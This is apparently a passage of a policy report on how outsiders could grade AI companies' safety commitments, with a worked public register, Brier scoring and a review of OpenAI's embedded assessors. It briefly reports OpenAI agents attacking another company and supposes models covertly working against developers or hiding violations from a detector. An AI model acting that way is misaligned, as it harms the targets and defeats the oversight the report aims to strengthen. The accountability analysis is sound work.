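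Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the redactions mean that readers must rely on METR's judgement for a central claim about the company.

The October and November findings are more worrying together than separately. In October METR was reassured mainly by the limits of the models' abilities, and in November it found those abilities growing about twice as fast as before.

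The November estimate also comes close to an observed doubling, although Anthropic said its declaration didn't rest on observation. Both could be right, since METR measured only well-specified tasks while the threshold concerns overall capabilities, and the two use different baselines. But if current models had already caused the doubling, it would be harder for Anthropic to argue that none of them is highly capable and so avoid an outside review. Much of the evidence that would help outsiders decide is redacted.

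### Which clauses changed anything

OpenAI's rule for Critical models had the most visible effect. It led the company to monitor all of Astra's tool use, move the model's research into more secure environments and restrict access at release. Because of the rule, OpenAI also had a specific finding to announce on 7 August, more than three weeks before the designation.

The breach makes it hard to know how much of OpenAI's caution was due to the rule. OpenAI had already begun tightening security because its agents had attacked another company, and it might have treated Astra just as cautiously without a framework. The best evidence that the rule had an effect is the monitoring OpenAI added on 7 August, which it explicitly tied to the possibility that Astra was Critical.

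Other clauses were loose enough to allow almost any decision. OpenAI had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it chose the tests, set the passing scores and judged the result. Anthropic expected to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, an equally loose standard.

Anthropic withdrew the most demanding clause, its original promise to pause, in February 2026, less than nine months before making its declaration. The declaration could have forced Anthropic to pause under the old policy, but under the new one it led at most to a review and some additional reporting.

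Anthropic's reason for the withdrawal was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Reaching the threshold didn't disprove that, but it did show how much the withdrawal mattered. When version 3 came out, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw nothing in it likely to bind Anthropic in an important way, and that it fell short especially on automated research. Events have mostly supported him so far, though the outside review could still prove him partly wrong.

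### What further cases would show

Two cases are too few to show whether clauses about distant capabilities change what companies do, especially since one followed an accident and the other rests on an expectation.

Suppose companies that take their clauses seriously delay a dangerous model 90% of the time, while companies that ignore their clauses delay 60% of the time if an accident has just embarrassed them and 10% of the time otherwise. A delay after an accident then favours the view that a company is serious by only 1.5 to 1 (90 ÷ 60). A delay without an accident favours it by 9 to 1 (90 ÷ 10). It would take six delays after accidents to provide stronger evidence than one delay without an accident (1.5⁶ ≈ 11).

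The most useful case would therefore be one in which a model crosses a threshold in a quiet month, when its safeguards are several months from ready and a rival is about to release a similar model. If the company waited, its clause would probably be a large part of the reason. OpenAI could face such a case in biology or AI self-improvement, where its April 2025 framework has the same unfinished halting rule.

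Anthropic's case will become clearer sooner. If its next Risk Report identifies a highly capable model and comes with a critical outside review, the public will have received something that Anthropic would not have had to provide without the declaration. If Anthropic instead decides that the threshold has arrived but that no current model has crossed it, the clause will have required almost nothing.

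## What disclosure would let outsiders grade these documents

Outsiders had trouble grading OpenAI's halting rule and Anthropic's research threshold because neither company had settled in advance what evidence it would publish and who would judge it. People in accounting, economic forecasting and medicine have worked on similar problems for longer, with mixed results. AI companies and governments could copy what worked.

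### Rules from other fields

Large companies in the European Union must report on their environmental and social effects under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which define "short term", "medium term" and "long term". The current general standard is *ESRS 1* (2026), from EFRAG, the body that advises the European Commission on the standards. The short term is the period of a company's financial statements, normally a year. The medium term runs from then up to five years, and the long term is anything beyond that. A company may define the medium or long term differently if the standard periods would give readers irrelevant information. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026) says this version was officially published on 21 September 2026, and companies must use it from the 2027 financial year.

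By comparison, Britain's 2021 AI strategy called an action "long-term" if it was due in 12 months or more. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which applies can't tell when to check. AI also changes too quickly for a five-year "medium term" to be very useful, so an AI document should give a calendar date for every statement it can.

A target can also disappear before anyone checks it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 companies with carbon emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared. Finland's national airline, Finnair, was in the second group. Its 2020 accounts didn't mention its old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate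 Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

If the other 633 companies all met their targets, the success rate is 61% of all 1,041 companies, or 88% of the 721 whose targets didn't disappear. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the company had disclosed it. A target should therefore stay on a public list until its owner publishes a result, even if the owner has dropped the target.

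Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and the public finances, must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. Its evaluations separate the effects of policies that ministers announced after the forecast from errors in the forecast. Forecasters can copy this by listing their assumptions at the start, so that readers can later tell poor judgement from changed circumstances.

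Medical researchers can make a useless drug look effective by measuring a dozen outcomes and reporting the one that improved. Since 2005, leading journals have therefore required them to register a trial, including its main outcome, before enrolling patients. Registration isn't enough on its own, because someone also has to compare the results with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without explanation. OpenAI could likewise register now how it will measure the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028.

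AI forecasters have done some of this voluntarily. In 2025 a group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its first predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, an advance the scenario placed a year after its start would take about 18 months (12 ÷ 0.65).

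The AI Futures Project pointed out that one of its forecasts arguably got too harsh a grade. The group had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research work in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study that pointed to a lower figure. By late 2025 the speed-up was roughly what the group had assumed for the start of the year, so AI had improved a good deal, but from a lower starting point. A forecast of change should therefore include the starting value, so that readers can tell a wrong baseline from a wrong rate.

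### A register, field by field

A publisher could apply all these rules by keeping a public register with one entry for each statement. The last column of the table shows how Larkmoor, the invented AI company, might register its promise to publish a security audit.

| Field | What the publisher enters | Larkmoor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement type | Commitment, if-then commitment, goal, forecast, recommendation or scenario | Commitment |
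| Actor | The body and the office responsible | Larkmoor; head of security |
| Date or condition | A calendar date, or a test result that triggers the duty | 30 June 2027 |
| Measure | A quantity or standard, with its starting value | An outside audit of every server that holds model weights; no earlier audit exists |
| Evidence | What the public will see, and when | The auditor's report, with every redaction marked |
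| Judge | Who decides the outcome, and who hears disputes | Any reader; a named arbitrator for disputes |
| Probability | The chance of success, for goals and forecasts | None |
| Dependencies | Events outside the actor's control, and assumptions | The auditor delivers its report by 31 May |
| Version history | Every wording, with its date and the reason for each change | First version, 10 January 2027 |
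| Closing status | The outcome, or "open" | Open |

Specifying the measure and the evidence takes the most work, and someone eventually has to do it. Wang and colleagues had to write their own yes-or-no tests for the 2023 White House commitments because the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had fulfilled them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did about each commitment. They also want commitments tailored to the companies that sign them, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't build models.

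Larkmoor has to list its dependencies when it makes the promise. If its auditor goes bankrupt in May, readers can see that Larkmoor named this risk in advance. If Larkmoor blames a staff shortage that it never listed, readers can give that excuse less weight.

The version history would also satisfy the duty to list changes that Zhu proposes, including changes that move a promise to another document.

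The closing status needs more choices than "met" and "missed". A reasonable list is met on time, met late, partly met, missed, withdrawn, replaced, not triggered, and impossible to determine. The success rate should cover every statement whose original date has passed. The judge should grade a reworded statement against its first wording unless the change was immaterial. A goal that Larkmoor meets early should count only from its original date, so that early successes don't inflate the success rate.

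Suppose Larkmoor sets ten goals for 2027. It meets five, misses one, withdraws two, and replaces two with easier goals that it then meets. If Larkmoor ignores the withdrawn goals and counts the easier ones as successes, it can report seven out of eight, or 88%. The register would show five out of ten. It would also list the two withdrawals separately, because dropping a goal can be the right decision.

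### Separate rules for promises, forecasts and scenarios

A judge should mark each commitment as kept or broken. Larkmoor could add that it was only three days late, but readers should also see that it broke the commitment. Commitments shouldn't carry a probability, because a promise with a 70% chance of being kept is a goal. A company that seriously doubts it can keep a promise should label it a goal from the start.

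An if-then commitment needs regular reports even when nothing has happened. For example, the company could publish its latest test result every six months and state whether the condition had been met. If it declares a threshold met because of what it expects from future models, as Anthropic did, it should also give the date by which it expects a model to cross the threshold.

Forecasts get a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. Goals can get both, since a judge can decide whether a company met a goal and also score the company's stated confidence in meeting it.

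Scenarios need signposts, observable events that would make one scenario look more or less likely than another. The publisher would choose them when it releases the scenarios and report on them at set dates. For the OECD's four scenarios of 2030, one signpost might be whether the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles at least every six months during 2027. Suppose the OECD gives this an 80% chance in the scenario where progress accelerates and a 20% chance in the one where it slows. If it happens, the odds of the first scenario relative to the second should rise fourfold (80 ÷ 20), whereas an event equally likely in both would leave those odds unchanged.

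Reporting dates need to be firm, because even committed forecasters can fall behind. The AI 2027 group intends to update its forecasts of AI progress regularly, but its second-quarter update for 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came out late, partly because the group was busy with other publications.

### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

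Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Larkmoor gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the event happens, the forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

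Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating what they believe. Suppose Larkmoor believes that a goal has probability q of success but publishes p. Its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Larkmoor can't change the first term, but it can make the second term zero by publishing p = q. If it believes 70%, its expected score is 0.21 if it publishes 70% and 0.25 if it exaggerates and publishes 90%.

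The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has graded 69 since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives its success rate as 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It deserves credit for publishing so many misses, but readers can't tell from the rate alone whether 48% is good, because an author who makes bold predictions should expect to miss many of them.

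### What six of Anthropic's goals can reveal

Anthropic stated its confidence in four of its closed Roadmap goals in words rather than numbers. One of these goals, on upholding Claude's Constitution, had three parts with separate confidence levels, so there are six statements to score. The table treats "high confidence" as 90% and "moderate confidence" as 70%, though Anthropic chose neither number.

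| Statement | Confidence | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" security projects | High | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Finish the data-retention report | High | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Match the bug bounties | Moderate | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Moderate | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Carry out the rest of the alignment assessments | High | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
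| Update the Constitution and check training data against it | Moderate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The errors add up to 1.50, so the Brier score is 0.25 (1.50 ÷ 6). Anthropic would have done equally well by answering 50% every time.

However, both zeros are debatable, because Anthropic did part of the work in each case. If a judge accepted the training-data work, the score would improve from 0.25 to 0.18. If the judge accepted the work in both cases, it would be 0.05, which is excellent. The choice of judge matters more here than the choice of percentages, since using 80% and 60% instead of 90% and 70% would only change the original score to 0.23.

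With only six statements, the score also depends heavily on luck. Suppose Anthropic's confidence was exactly right, so that each "high" goal really had a 90% chance and each "moderate" goal a 70% chance, independently of the others. It would score 0.15 on average, but 0.25 or worse about one time in five. Even the harshest grading is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

Outsiders could learn more from thirty goals at a single confidence level. If each goal had a 90% chance of being met, Anthropic would have a 7% chance of missing six or more. If the true chance were 60%, the likelihood of missing that many would be over 99%. Telling 90% from 80% would still be hard, because at 80% the likelihood would be only 57%. Anthropic set just twelve goals in 2026, at mixed confidence levels, so outsiders would need several years of its goals to judge its calibration.

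### Three statements rewritten

One long-term goal in Anthropic's archive is for serious violations of Claude's Constitution, of a kind Claude itself could detect, to be "rare or require explicit jailbreaks". This goal would be valuable if anyone could check it, but Anthropic doesn't define "rare" or set a date. China's AI Plus plan gives a number and a year but doesn't define the "penetration rate" it will measure. OpenAI's agreement with AMD gives a start date for the first gigawatt but not for the other five.

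The table rewrites all three as register entries. The new dates, measures and probabilities are invented.

| Field | Anthropic's goal | China's target | OpenAI's compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Serious violations are "rare" | Penetration of AI agents and smart devices passes 70% by 2027 | Six gigawatts of AMD chips |
| Type | Goal | Goal | Commitment for the first gigawatt; forecast for all six |
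| Actor | Anthropic; head of alignment | A named ministry | OpenAI; head of infrastructure |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 for the first; 31 December 2031 for all six |
| Measure | Fewer than 10 violations per million conversations, leaving out jailbreaks | 70% of people over 15 used an AI agent on at least four days in the past month; devices counted separately | Power drawn by AMD systems working for OpenAI |
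| Evidence | Sample size, violations found, and share of planted violations detected | Survey questions, sample and response rate | Quarterly list of sites, with megawatts running and contracted |
| Judge | An outside assessor who draws the sample | Statisticians outside the ministry | An auditor who can see the meter readings |
| Probability | 70% | 60% | None for the first; 50% for all six |
| Dependencies | Covers only conversations Anthropic may store | Same definition of "agent" in every survey | Chip deliveries, permits and power connections |
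| Version history | Replaces wording of February 2026 | Replaces wording of August 2025 | Replaces wording of October 2025 |
| Closing status | Open | Open | Open |

Anthropic's entry requires planted violations because the company would use Claude to look for Claude's mistakes. Suppose Claude finds eight violations in a million conversations, which seems to meet the goal. If it finds only 80% of the violations the assessor planted, the real number is probably about ten (8 ÷ 0.8), and Anthropic has narrowly missed the goal.

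Whether China meets its target could depend on the definition. If 85% of people had tried an agent at least once but only 50% used one every week, the government could report success or failure from the same survey. The rewritten target may be harder than the State Council intended, but if it chose an easier definition, readers would at least know what it was.

The rewritten compute figure counts only chips that have power, so undelivered or unconnected servers wouldn't help OpenAI meet it. It also doesn't present a six-gigawatt forecast as a promise.

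### Secrets, lawsuits and easy goals

Companies can reasonably object that some of this evidence would help thieves or competitors. European sustainability rules face the same objection, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) lets a company omit certain information, including facts that could seriously damage its commercial position. A similar exception would be sensible for AI, provided that the register keeps the entry and marks the gap, and that the judge sees what the company withheld. For many promises, the public needs only a signed yes-or-no answer from an assessor, who can confirm, for example, that a model scored below a danger threshold without describing the test.

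A company can also fix the wording of a confidential text in advance by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out a well-protected text from its hash, but anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the hash and confirm that the wording hasn't changed. Larkmoor could do this with a confidential passing score before it tests a model. Publishing the hash doesn't oblige Larkmoor to reveal the score afterwards, so the register should also include a commitment to reveal it by a set date.

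Lawyers may worry that every missed goal will become evidence in a lawsuit. Clear labels should help, since even American securities law treats forecasts differently from statements of present fact. Under the European Commission's new text, a company can also update its estimates of future financial effects in light of new information without having made a reporting "error". A regulator could follow this model and fine companies for false or omitted entries, but not for missing an honestly labelled goal. It should still be able to fine a company that privately gave a goal a 30% chance but published 80%.

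The register would also give companies a reason to set goals they could hardly miss, because comparing Brier scores would reward the less ambitious ones. A company whose goals all have a 95% chance of success can expect a score of about 0.05, far better than the 0.24 that a company honestly pursuing goals with a 60% chance can expect.

Outside forecasters could expose this by estimating the chance of meeting each goal when the company announces it. If they gave nearly every goal a 95% chance, readers would know that the goals were easy. Some people are already willing to make forecasts like these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a public survey that asked people to forecast AI progress over the year. Forecasting a company's internal project is harder because outsiders know less about it, but even a rough estimate would help readers distinguish an easy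 goal, such as writing a report, from a hard one, such as solving a research problem.

Any measure can also become a target that people meet without achieving its purpose. OpenAI could switch on chips with no useful work to do, and Anthropic could train Claude in a way that happened to hide violations from the detector. Adding a second measure makes this harder. The compute entry could include how busy the chips are, and the assessor could read a random sample of conversations that Claude had classified as harmless. A judge should also be able to record that a company met the wording of a goal but defeated its purpose.

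The cost is a concern, but a manageable one. Companies in Europe complained that sustainability reporting was burdensome, and the EU has since simplified it. EFRAG's draft removed 61% of the compulsory items, and EFRAG estimated that the revised standards would save companies an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. An AI register should stay short for the same reason. A company that had 50 entries and spent two hours on each every quarter would need 400 hours a year, less than a quarter of one full-time job. Collecting the underlying evidence would take more time, but a company needs much of it anyway to know whether its plans are working.

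### Who could judge

Readers can judge many entries themselves. For example, anyone can see whether a company has published an audit. But readers need help when the evidence is inside the company. The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 could provide some of that help, since they work inside the company but belong to outside organisations.

| Assessor | Main subject | Terms |
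|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
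| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of them could confirm facts needed to grade OpenAI's promises, though none has the job of grading them. METR, for example, might be able to confirm whether OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour it was supposed to catch.

The terms protect the assessors in some ways. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

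Other terms would be a problem for a judge. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to give them more access than the agreement provides. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its complete findings to a board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI's duties for Critical models begin during development, so Transluce might find evidence that OpenAI had broken one and be unable to publish it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

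The programme shows why a register would be useful. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

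Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. In a register, the September pledge would still have its own entry, with a list of what "employee-like" included. OpenAI could mark it "partly met" or "open" and give a date for the rest, but it couldn't grade the programme against a different pledge instead.

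OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, give a company time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but unnecessary for a missed deadline. A judge should therefore publish the closing status of each entry on a set date and withhold any dangerous details until later.

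OpenAI chose its assessors and can decline to invite them back. An assessor that wants a longer second project, as Transluce does in early 2027, has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the company. A company could reduce this pressure by appointing an assessor for a fixed term of several years and letting a regulator or an independent board committee choose the replacement. If an assessor left early, the register should show who ended the arrangement and include the assessor's own explanation.
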